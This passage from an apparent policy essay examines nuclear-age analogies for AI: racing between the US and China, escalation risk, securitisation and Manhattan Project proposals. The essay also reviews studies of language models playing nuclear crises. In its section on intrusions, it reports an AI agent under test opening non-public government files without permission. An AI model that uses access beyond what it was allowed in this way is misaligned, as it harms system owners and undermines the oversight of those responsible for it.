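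American leaders have also said that they are racing. Under President Biden, according to Axios reporters quoted in Transformer, every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Trump wrote in the foreword to his 2025 AI policy that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", according to Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in favour of measures that "slow geopolitical rivals".

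There is some evidence that China is racing too, though it is thinner. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan in AI investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The reported travel advice weakens the claim that talent moves freely. American limits on chip sales also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. If China does so in response to the limits, and the United States then tightens them in reply, the two countries are reacting to each other as an arms race requires, though over technology rather than weapons.

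The public evidence therefore suggests that American companies are in a commercial race, and that the American government talks of racing but does not act on it consistently. It does not show that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. But a state can change course quickly, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

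In September 2026 some of the competitors called for a joint slowdown. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first measure without waiting for others. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, writing, "We are leading China, and all others" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

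A company that asks its competitors to slow down with it is admitting that competition makes it move faster than it would like, which is good evidence that the commercial race is real. The request does not show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both games a player does better when its rival holds back, whether or not it intends to hold back itself. Anthropic's decision to accept evaluators without waiting for others is more informative than the essay, since a company that planned to race in secret would not want evaluators.

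Governments could learn from the same idea. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed later that month to hold talks on advanced AI. Talks alone may do little to change what each side expects, but inspections would also reduce the harm from misplaced trust. Suppose inspections let a country that was holding quickly notice that its rival was racing and catch up, raising the value of holding while the rival races from 1 to 1.8. In the assurance game, holding would then be the better choice if the country saw at least a 17 percent chance that its rival would hold too.

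## Can borrowed deterrence logic make escalation more likely?

Governments sometimes get into wars that neither side planned, which strategists call inadvertent escalation. One government takes a step it considers harmless or defensive, another mistakes it for the start of an attack, and each response provokes a stronger one. Critics of the nuclear comparison fear that officials who think about AI in terms of surprise attacks and decisive weapons are more likely to make this mistake.

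### When attacking first looks sensible

Schelling showed in 1960 that two governments can go to war only because each fears that the other will strike first. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. If it waits and the attack comes, it loses *W*. If it attacks first, it loses *S* whether or not the rival had planned anything, because the rival will fight back. If it has publicly promised to respond to a provocation, doing nothing also costs it *R* in lost reputation. Attacking first then looks better on average if

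*pW* + *R* > *S*, which means *p* > (*S* − *R*)/*W*.

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | *W* | *S* | *R* | Attacking looks better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side could retaliate after any attack | 100 | 95 | 0 | 95% |
| Attacking first would help somewhat | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Attacking first seems decisive | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| The same, after a public threat | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20% |

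Four developments could push a government past its threshold. An ambiguous intrusion into its computers raises *p*. A belief that whoever moves first will win lowers *S* compared with *W*. Automation leaves less time to check whether *p* is right, and a public threat raises *R*. All four could happen without anyone mentioning nuclear weapons, so the critics' argument depends on whether nuclear-style reasoning leads officials to put worse estimates into the formula.

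### Mistaking spying for an attack

James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* how a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that someone was attacking its nuclear forces. One way is to mistake espionage for sabotage:

1. Spies from country A enter the network behind country B's early-warning satellites, to learn how the satellites work.
2. B finds their code, and sees that the same access would let A blind the satellites.
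3. B's officials reason that an attacker would want to blind them just before launching missiles.
4. B disperses its missiles and raises their alert level.
5. A sees these preparations, does not know that B has found its spies, and concludes that B is getting ready to attack.

Malware could also spread by accident from an ordinary military network to a nuclear one, or B could blame A for something a third party did. Acton adds that these operations can be dangerous even if they fail, because a state that fears losing its weapons could decide to use them.

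Borrowed reasoning matters most when B's officials interpret an intruder's code, which seldom shows what the intruder intends. If one in 50 such intrusions is preparation for an attack, B should put the chance of an attack at about 2 percent. An official thinking of Pearl Harbor might start at 30 percent instead. A speaker on the Texas National Security Review podcast *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026) called it "kind of irresponsible" to compare cyber operations to Pearl Harbor or 9/11, because poor analogies draw attention to worst cases and to events unlikely to happen at all.

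A large war game suggests that people are more careful than this. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players simulate a crisis between nuclear-armed states to test whether uncertainty about the technology would lead them to attack early or hold back. Some teams learned that their nuclear command systems had cyber weaknesses, and some could break into the other side's. Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they were more inclined to automate their forces or let commanders launch without further orders, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

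Members of the public also favour milder responses to digital attacks than to physical ones. NSI (2018) published slides describing an experiment in which Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about nine versions of an attack on a power plant. The weapon was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and the effects included economic damage and loss of life. In survey experiments published in 2019, Schneider and Sarah Kreps found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after an attack by other means, even when they judged the two about equally serious. Strategists call such a barrier to escalation a firebreak, after the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire.

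This finding is a problem for the promise to treat a digital attack exactly like physical sabotage. If people accept that the weapon makes no difference, the firebreak weakens, and a later attack is more likely to lead to bombing. The promise is easiest to justify for attacks that kill people, because a government would probably face pressure to respond to them with force anyway.

### Fearing that the winner takes everything

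The case for preventive war over AI rests on the same fear as MAIM, that advanced AI would let one country dominate the world. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list such a war among the catastrophic risks. Mazarr writes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

In the formula, a rival's expected dominance makes *W* enormous, while attacking early keeps *S* comparatively small. CNAS (2026) divides the path to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The formula suggests that the most dangerous moment is when one country is about to get it, because an attack might still prevent the loss. But CNAS warns that the phases could blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can see it arrive. A government might then miss its chance to attack, or believe for years that its last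 chance had come.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to the development of AGI. Participants who thought that AGI would reward whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had. This is the clearest evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage goes together with support for drastic action. However, RAND did not assign these beliefs at random, and people who already favour drastic action may also be quicker to believe that AGI is decisive.

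Schneider and colleagues did vary something similar, but with cyber weapons. Teams that had a way into the enemy's nuclear command systems became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. The researchers concluded that misplaced certainty threatened stability more than uncertainty and fear did. A government that trusts its own AI tools too much may therefore be more dangerous than one that fears its rival's.

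Nuclear history also gives reasons for restraint. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, and American leaders could expect to lose that advantage. In 1950 the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he publicly favoured attacking Soviet nuclear sites, and NSC-68, the main American strategy document of that year, rejected preventive war. An official who remembers only the race for the bomb would learn that getting there first is what counts, and would miss this evidence that a country can accept the loss of a monopoly.

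### Less time to decide

AI can speed up a conventional war by finding targets and coordinating weapons faster than people could. Horowitz describes how a government that expects to lose within hours may fear that it will have no time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, or that the enemy will kill its leaders first. It may therefore let commanders launch without asking, or plan to launch as soon as sensors report an attack. Either arrangement leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false, and people under time pressure rely more on snap judgements.

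Horowitz argues that the risks states take depend on what they believe about a technology as well as on how well it works. He divides the life of a military technology into three periods:

- **Automation bias.** Expectations run ahead of what the machine can do. In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, partly because their operators trusted the system's identification.
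- **Trust gap.** The machine has improved, but people trust it less than they should, often because of earlier accidents. In the American Civil War, Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available.
- **Calibration.** Experience brings people's expectations into line with what the machine can do.

Strategic stability is most at risk during the period of automation bias, when states are eager enough to deploy a system that is not yet reliable. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Slightly too much suspicion can be useful, since an officer who doubts a good warning system will check its alarms.

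As a rough illustration, suppose an early-warning system produces one serious false alarm a year. If the officer on duty catches 99 percent of them, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one gets past over 30 years. If the officer trusts the machine and catches only 90 percent, the chance is 96 percent. Other people would still have to believe the alarm, but they may trust the same machine.

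States that doubt their second-strike capability have more reason to take such risks, and Horowitz suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might find automation tempting. Autocratic leaders who distrust their officers might also want machines that cannot disobey. By most accounts, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass launch authority to lower commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer. The system was meant to make retaliation certain, which shows that pursuing deterrence can lead a state to remove people from decisions.

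*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game set in a future East Asian crisis in which the United States, China and others had autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also suspected that machines would be worse than people at recognising signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. The study used only one game, designed before today's language models existed, so it shows how escalation could happen but not how often it would.

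There are good reasons to expect less danger than this. Horowitz notes that military leaders want weapons that work and usually want to keep control of them. An AI system that recognised a missile launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that arguments about AI causing instability had largely gone untested.

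### Threats that bind the person who makes them

In September 1962 Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would not tolerate offensive Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 16 October, after American aircraft had photographed them, he told his advisers that he should have said the month before that he did not care. But because he had said he would not allow the missiles, he thought doing nothing would increase the risk.

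In the formula, the warning raised *R*. Political scientists call this an audience cost, the loss of support a leader suffers at home for failing to carry out a threat. Michael Tomz measured it in 2007 with a survey of 1,127 Americans, who read about a president responding to an invasion of another country. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened to intervene and then did not than when he stayed out from the start.

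Leaders often avoid the penalty for backing down, however. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in August 2013, he asked Congress to authorise air strikes, then accepted an agreement for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually keep their threats vague to stay flexible, and that voters care more about the policy than about whether it matches the leader's words.

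Defenders of deterrence reply that a clear threat can prevent war by preventing misjudgement. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence line in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war for a country it had seemed willing to leave undefended. Stalin had other reasons to approve the invasion, including the communist victory in China, but he probably also expected the United States to stay out. Even Kennedy's warning may have failed because it came too late, months after Khrushchev had decided to send the missiles.

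Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different acts. An army crossing a border is unmistakable, so a rival facing a clear threat knows what to avoid, and the leader who made the threat rarely has to act on a false alarm. By contrast, a leader who publicly promises to punish any hostile use of AI has to decide what to do every time something suspicious happens. The rival may also miss the warning if the threat takes the form of a cyber operation. Slides published by NSI report that war games had provided no evidence that cyber operations work as signals, partly because the target struggles to connect the act with its effect.

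### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also studied escalation by having language models play national leaders. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* found, across 21 games and 329 turns, that nuclear attacks seldom made opponents back down. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

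At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would destroy the other country. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it made such a threat.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
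|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the simulation had replaced a lesser step it chose. No model ever chose one of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

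Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play more than anything else. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3 percent chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. But Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

The models also justified their moves with familiar ideas about credibility. In one game Claude escalated, arguing that backing down would teach "every rival worldwide" that pressure worked. Payne found that high credibility could make matters worse. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each rated the other's threats highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

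Payne suggests that the models may have used nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and he calls for checking the models against human behaviour. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Those models were older than Payne's, so newer ones may behave differently.

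The rules of a wargame may affect escalation as much as the choice of model does. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The players set their own goals and could make any move they liked. They avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that they cannot separate the effect of the goals from that of the free choice of moves. Even if the models went to war in half of all games, three peaceful games in a row would happen by chance one time in eight.

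Leo Keay, writing for RUSI, ran hundreds of simulations of American nuclear strategy, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides usually used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, not when their survival was at stake, and they generally kept that use limited. Keay gave the model military doctrine and historical cases and required it to weigh escalation against restraint, which may explain some of the caution. Payne used an escalation ladder adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, and prompts that described a declining power and a last opportunity. In both studies, the researcher's framing is a plausible reason for the result.

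A language model advising a government in a crisis may give more aggressive advice if the prompt describes the situation as a contest that one side must win than if it asks how to end the crisis. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, suspect that the models also learn a bias towards coercion from the many Cold War texts in their training data. If so, the models could pass nuclear-style reasoning on to officials even if the officials never use the analogy themselves.

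### When no government ordered the intrusion

In 2026, AI agents being tested entered computer systems they had no permission to use. In one case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. No state had ordered it to, so it is unclear whom an Australian threat of retaliation could have deterred.

Threatening the agent would make little sense. It has no cities or career to lose, and if a warning in its instructions did change its behaviour, that would be engineering rather than deterrence. The American government had not chosen the act, so a threat against Washington could not have stopped it. Punishing Washington for it would have weakened its reason for restraint.

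The company is a better target, because it decides how securely to run its tests. Suppose better precautions cost 3 units and cut the chance of an intrusion from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. A penalty above 200 units (3/0.015) then makes the precautions worth buying. If the authorities discover only half of all intrusions, the penalty has to be above 400. It could take the form of fines, lawsuits or the loss of government contracts. These are tools of domestic law, closer to the rules for a chemical plant than to nuclear deterrence.

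A violent response was unthinkable because Australia and the United States are allies. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory had opened files on an American military network, a president who had promised to retaliate for any AI intrusion would have had to choose between punishing an accident and appearing weak. This is a version of Acton's third danger, in which a state is blamed for someone else's act.

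Payne's game includes a similar situation. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of matches, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so the opponent saw an attack. In several games, a model noticed that its accident had made it look more reckless than it was and used that reputation to press its advantage.

If victims forgave every apparent accident, a hostile state could disguise an operation as a runaway test. A victim might judge the other government by what it does after the discovery. A government with nothing to hide can order the company to stop the agent, hand over its records and pay for the damage. A guilty government could forge records, but to appear innocent it would still have to stop the operation and give up some of what it gained. Governments need a way to talk quickly for this to work, and it works better if leaders have not already promised to retaliate.

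*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise simulating a crisis of this general kind. Participants played the heads of the main American national security departments and advised the president on a response. Four discussions among Americans cannot show how a foreign government would react, particularly one that suspected the United States of lying about who was in control.

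### Separating the analogy from the technology

These studies provide some evidence that AI and cyber tools can affect escalation, but much less about whether nuclear-style reasoning does, because researchers almost never varied it.

| Study | Who played or answered | What differed | Did nuclear-style reasoning vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps and Schneider | American public | Weapon and effects | No |
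| Schneider and colleagues | 580 players | Cyber access and weaknesses | No |
| RAND, 2020 | Players in one game | Nothing | No |
| Predd and colleagues | People playing American officials | Participants' own beliefs about AGI | Partly, but not at random |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts, and language models | Type of player and details of the crisis | No |
| Payne | Three language models | Model, scenario and deadline | No, since every game drew on Cold War theory |
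| League and Dawson | Language models | Weapons and goals | No |

Blair and colleagues' experiments varied the historical analogy, but they measured support for a decision the president had already made. Nobody has described the same AI crisis to people with and without the nuclear analogy and asked them what to do.

Such an experiment would be simple to design. Everyone would read that a foreign AI agent had entered a military network. Half would also read a briefing comparing the incident to a nuclear first strike, and the other half a briefing comparing it to an industrial accident. Each person would then choose a response, from a private complaint to an air strike. If half of one group chose a forceful response, researchers would need about 800 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-percentage-point difference, roughly the average effect that Blair and colleagues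 found.

A survey of 1,600 people is affordable, but it would measure the opinions of people who had a few minutes to think and no responsibility for the result. A war game is closer to how governments decide, because players argue with one another and live with the consequences for several turns. But each team counts as only one observation, so with five players in a team, the same test would need about 8,000 people, nearly fourteen times as many as played in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

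## What is securitisation, and has the nuclear comparison securitised AI?

Officials who fear that AI resembles the bomb might classify research, override ordinary laws or fund a state crash programme, even in peacetime. Critics call this securitisation, but they often use the word to mean little more than alarm. Political scientists define it more narrowly, which makes it possible to check whether securitisation has happened.

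### Claims, measures and audiences

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarises securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker with some authority claims that something urgently threatens the survival of a thing people value, usually the state, and asks for measures that normal politics would not allow. An audience, such as a legislature or the public, then accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, theorists call the attempt a securitising move.

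The Manhattan Project is an example of successful securitisation. Einstein's letter warned of the threat of a German bomb, and Roosevelt accepted the warning. The government then hid the project's spending from most of Congress, censored the press and moved farming families off the land at Hanford, in Washington state, where it made plutonium. By late 1944 American intelligence had concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left for that reason, but the project carried on.

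Other securitising moves have not yet clearly succeeded or failed. American officials have described Europe's use of Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, points out that this move succeeds only if European firms, voters and governments agree, and that many of them have had good experiences with Chinese technology and would lose money by giving it up.

### When is it too much?

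Securitisation theory explains how people come to accept that something is a threat, not whether the threat is real, so it cannot show that a policy is *overly* securitised. Judging that requires a separate test. An exceptional measure is excessive if its drawbacks are out of proportion to the harm it prevents, or if ordinary policy would have worked as well.

To illustrate the test with made-up numbers, suppose AI might cause a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm. An exceptional programme would prevent 60 percent of the expected harm but cause 4 units of harm a year through lost freedoms, lost research and spending. Ordinary regulation would prevent 40 percent and cause 1 unit.

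| Yearly chance of disaster | Net benefit of exceptional programme | Net benefit of ordinary regulation | Verdict on the exceptional programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 − 4 = −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Excessive, because it costs more than it saves |
| 1% | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Excessive, because regulation does better |
| 5% | 30 − 4 = 26 | 20 − 1 = 19 | Warranted |

The exceptional programme becomes the better choice once the yearly chance of disaster passes 1.5 percent. People who disagree about whether a policy is overly securitised may therefore be disagreeing about how likely the disaster is. Whether a policy is justified can also change over time. A measure that was justified while Germany might have been building a bomb needed a new justification once it was clear that Germany was not.

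A critic who blames the nuclear comparison for an excessive policy also has to show that the comparison helped persuade the audience.

### What American officials and scientists said

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 documents and statements about AI from American government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and from CNN and the *New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "militarization", then counted the codes and noted which occurred together.

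A study of 25 texts found two ways of treating AI as a security matter. Threat language names an enemy and justifies urgent, exceptional measures. Risk language describes harms that might arise from many sources and calls for precautions. Both differ from normal politics, in which people weigh safety against other goods. Two of the texts used only this third approach.

The contrast is sharpest between two official documents. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress, 10.7 percent of the codes concerned militarisation and 3.3 percent regulation. The report mentioned China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.6 percent of the codes concerned militarisation and 20.3 percent regulation. Across all the documents, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times.

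The highest share for militarisation, 43.7 percent, came from a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does not recommend policies. The figure is probably high because the report was about military AI, not because its writers were trying to alarm readers.

Nuclear comparisons come up only in passing in the study, and none of the codes in its published tables is about them. One example is the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify this as a threat claim made on behalf of all humanity, which securitisation theory calls macrosecuritisation. They also cite Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who predicted in 2017 that governments would consider extraordinary measures like those of the early nuclear decades.

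Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells trace threat language mainly to rivalry with China and to the habits of defence institutions. They count the idea of an arms race as part of that rivalry, so Cold War thinking has some role in their explanation, but they do not measure how much. Because their documents record only what speakers said, the study shows that Americans made many securitising moves but not which ones succeeded.

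### China's route

The nuclear comparison is not necessary for securitisation if China treated AI as a security matter without it. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He attributes this to old anxieties about technological backwardness and the leadership's concern for the security of its own rule, both heightened by great-power rivalry. In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), he describes how the success of OpenAI's chatbot made Chinese leaders fear for their ideological control and competitive position. They regulated generative AI to protect stability at home while pushing Chinese companies to catch up. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed Washington.

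None of these motives depends on nuclear history. The fear that a chatbot might spread forbidden ideas is more like the fear of a foreign newspaper than the fear of a bomb. Even in military matters, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) finds considerable Chinese admiration for American leadership and an aim of catching up with the United States rather than overtaking it.

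Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. For each place, they built a network linking terms that tend to appear within 15 words of each other. They looked for the term with the most links, terms linked to other well-linked terms, and the words most closely associated with "safety".

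| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High-risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Terms linked to other well-linked terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment | Generated content, labelling |
| Words closest to "safety" | Health, security | Robustness, reliability | Stability, evaluation |

They conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. European officials regulate AI as a product that needs a certificate. American officials treat it as an engineering system whose faults they have to manage in each industry. Chinese officials treat it as a service that could disturb public order. The published results contain no nuclear terms for any of the three governments.

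Some of this evidence is weaker than it appears. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 of the study's overlapping 15-word windows, the number a single use would produce. The Chinese link between safety and stability seems to rest on about nine uses of "stability". The European link between safety and health rests on far more uses of "health", but "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European law. The American texts also include Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The study is better evidence for the broad contrast between certificates, industries and content than for what each government means by safety.

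Together these studies make it likely that China securitised AI with little help from the nuclear comparison, which weakens the claim that the comparison turns AI into a security matter. The claim could still hold for the United States, because two countries can securitise AI for different reasons. Neither study set out to look for nuclear language, which could have appeared in speeches or private meetings without making a list of the most common words. Chinese leaders were also reacting partly to American policy, which nuclear comparisons may have influenced.

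Exceptional measures are also harder to identify in China. The theory contrasts emergency powers with normal politics, in which courts, elections and a free press restrain governments. The Chinese Communist Party already controls the press, so it can order companies to register their chatbots without invoking an emergency.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made the most explicit request for exceptional measures. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for American defence orders, which obliges suppliers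 to fill those orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

The comparison supported the request for speed, money and priority over other buyers. The recommendation did not call for secrecy, a military commander or a government laboratory, all of which the Manhattan Project had, and it did not mention safety tests. It also left the goal unclear, defining AGI both as AI "as good as or better than" people and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Physicists knew they had a bomb when it exploded in July 1945, but a programme with two definitions of success could spend for years without agreement on whether it had finished.

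As far as is publicly known, Congress has not set up the programme, so the Commission's proposal remains an attempt at securitisation. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2024) included the "Manhattan Project-like" plan among the report's new demands and quoted experts who thought the document made Washington look weak and defensive.

The case that the proposal would work better than ordinary policy is also weak. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about twenty times the latter figure for 2026 alone, without any such programme. Supporters could answer that companies spend on products, and that only a state would invest properly in protecting models from theft or adapting them for defence. But security rules and defence contracts could meet those needs without a race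 to AGI.

A year after the Commission's report, the White House used the same comparison for a different purpose. Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission praised the Manhattan Project for helping to win the Second World War and for laying the foundation of the Department of Energy and its national laboratories, which would run the new programme. *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared the mission in scale to the Apollo programme.

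The order asked the department to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. It required strict vetting of users and compliance with classification rules. Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) judged that the order "further tightens links between science and security". But the order also told officials to look for opportunities to work with foreign scientists, and it gave nobody new legal powers. Agencies had to act within existing law and budgets.

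The Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, has promised a steady flow of results instead of a single unveiling after years of work. "It's not like we're going under a rock," he said at a trade show in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. In July the Energy Department showed a video of its new platform and announced 278 awards to research teams, the largest for a $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, whereas the Army did not offer such terms at Los Alamos.

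Part of the mission does concern weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, is responsible for classified AI development (Jamison, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported a new challenge to speed up the design of weapons components, and more than $1.3 billion in planned Pentagon money for the next fiscal year. But the agency did classified computing for nuclear weapons long before anyone proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, so the mission's weapons work is weak evidence of the comparison's influence.

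The comparison did not persuade Congress. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil told FedScoop, in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. During the war, by contrast, Congress funded the Manhattan Project when most members did not know what it was. Although Genesis is described in dramatic language, its grants, committees and budget disputes are those of ordinary science policy.

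### Secrecy and lost exchange

These moves failed in Congress, but critics warn about what would happen if one succeeded, and their first concern is secrecy. Nuclear history supports that concern, because secrecy itself alerted a rival in 1942. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

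Secrecy also divided allies. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that prevented the United States from sharing atomic information with Britain. Although the law was meant to keep the technology in few hands, it gave Britain a reason to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

Zeng argues that treating AI as a security matter helps China mobilise people at home, but may push the country in an inward-looking, nationalistic direction that damages its AI industry and its hopes of leadership. In the United States, much of the secrecy around leading models comes from companies protecting their products from competitors. This secrecy would exist without any talk of national security, so the nuclear comparison does not explain all of it.

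### Borrowing the race and dropping the safety rules

Another alleged harm is weaker safety. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some safety organisations compare AI's dangers to those of the nuclear age while discarding the safety standards developed then.

Their main historical example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, and who helped to found modern risk analysis. He distinguished measuring a risk, which is a job for technical experts, from deciding how much risk is acceptable, which in a democracy belongs to elected representatives and regulators. He proposed that nuclear power should never expose anyone to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and recommended that designers aim for a far lower risk.

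Khlaaf and Myers West say that governments have not agreed on any such threshold for AI. Companies have relied on their own judgements instead, and have used the supposed race with China to argue for rapid military adoption. Terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" have exact meanings in engineering, but in AI they can now describe much weaker checks. Khlaaf and Myers West think the result could harm the United States itself, since an adversary could exploit unreliable AI in US weapons or power systems.

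The argument about thresholds is strong, because a test result cannot show that a system is safe enough until someone has decided how safe it must be. The accompanying history makes nuclear regulation look better than it was. Until 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Plants that made material for bombs, such as Hanford, largely escaped outside regulation and contaminated the land around them. Starr's upper limit was not strict either. Applied to everyone in a country of 300 million people, it would allow 30,000 deaths a year.

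These facts support their fear better than their own account does. The Cold War race weakened safety mainly in secret military plants, where the public could not ask questions. Civilian reactors became safer under regulators who worked in the open. Anyone who wants to apply nuclear safety standards to AI should therefore take them from civilian power stations, and be wary of security claims that would have AI treated like the secret military plants.

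### Racing without rules

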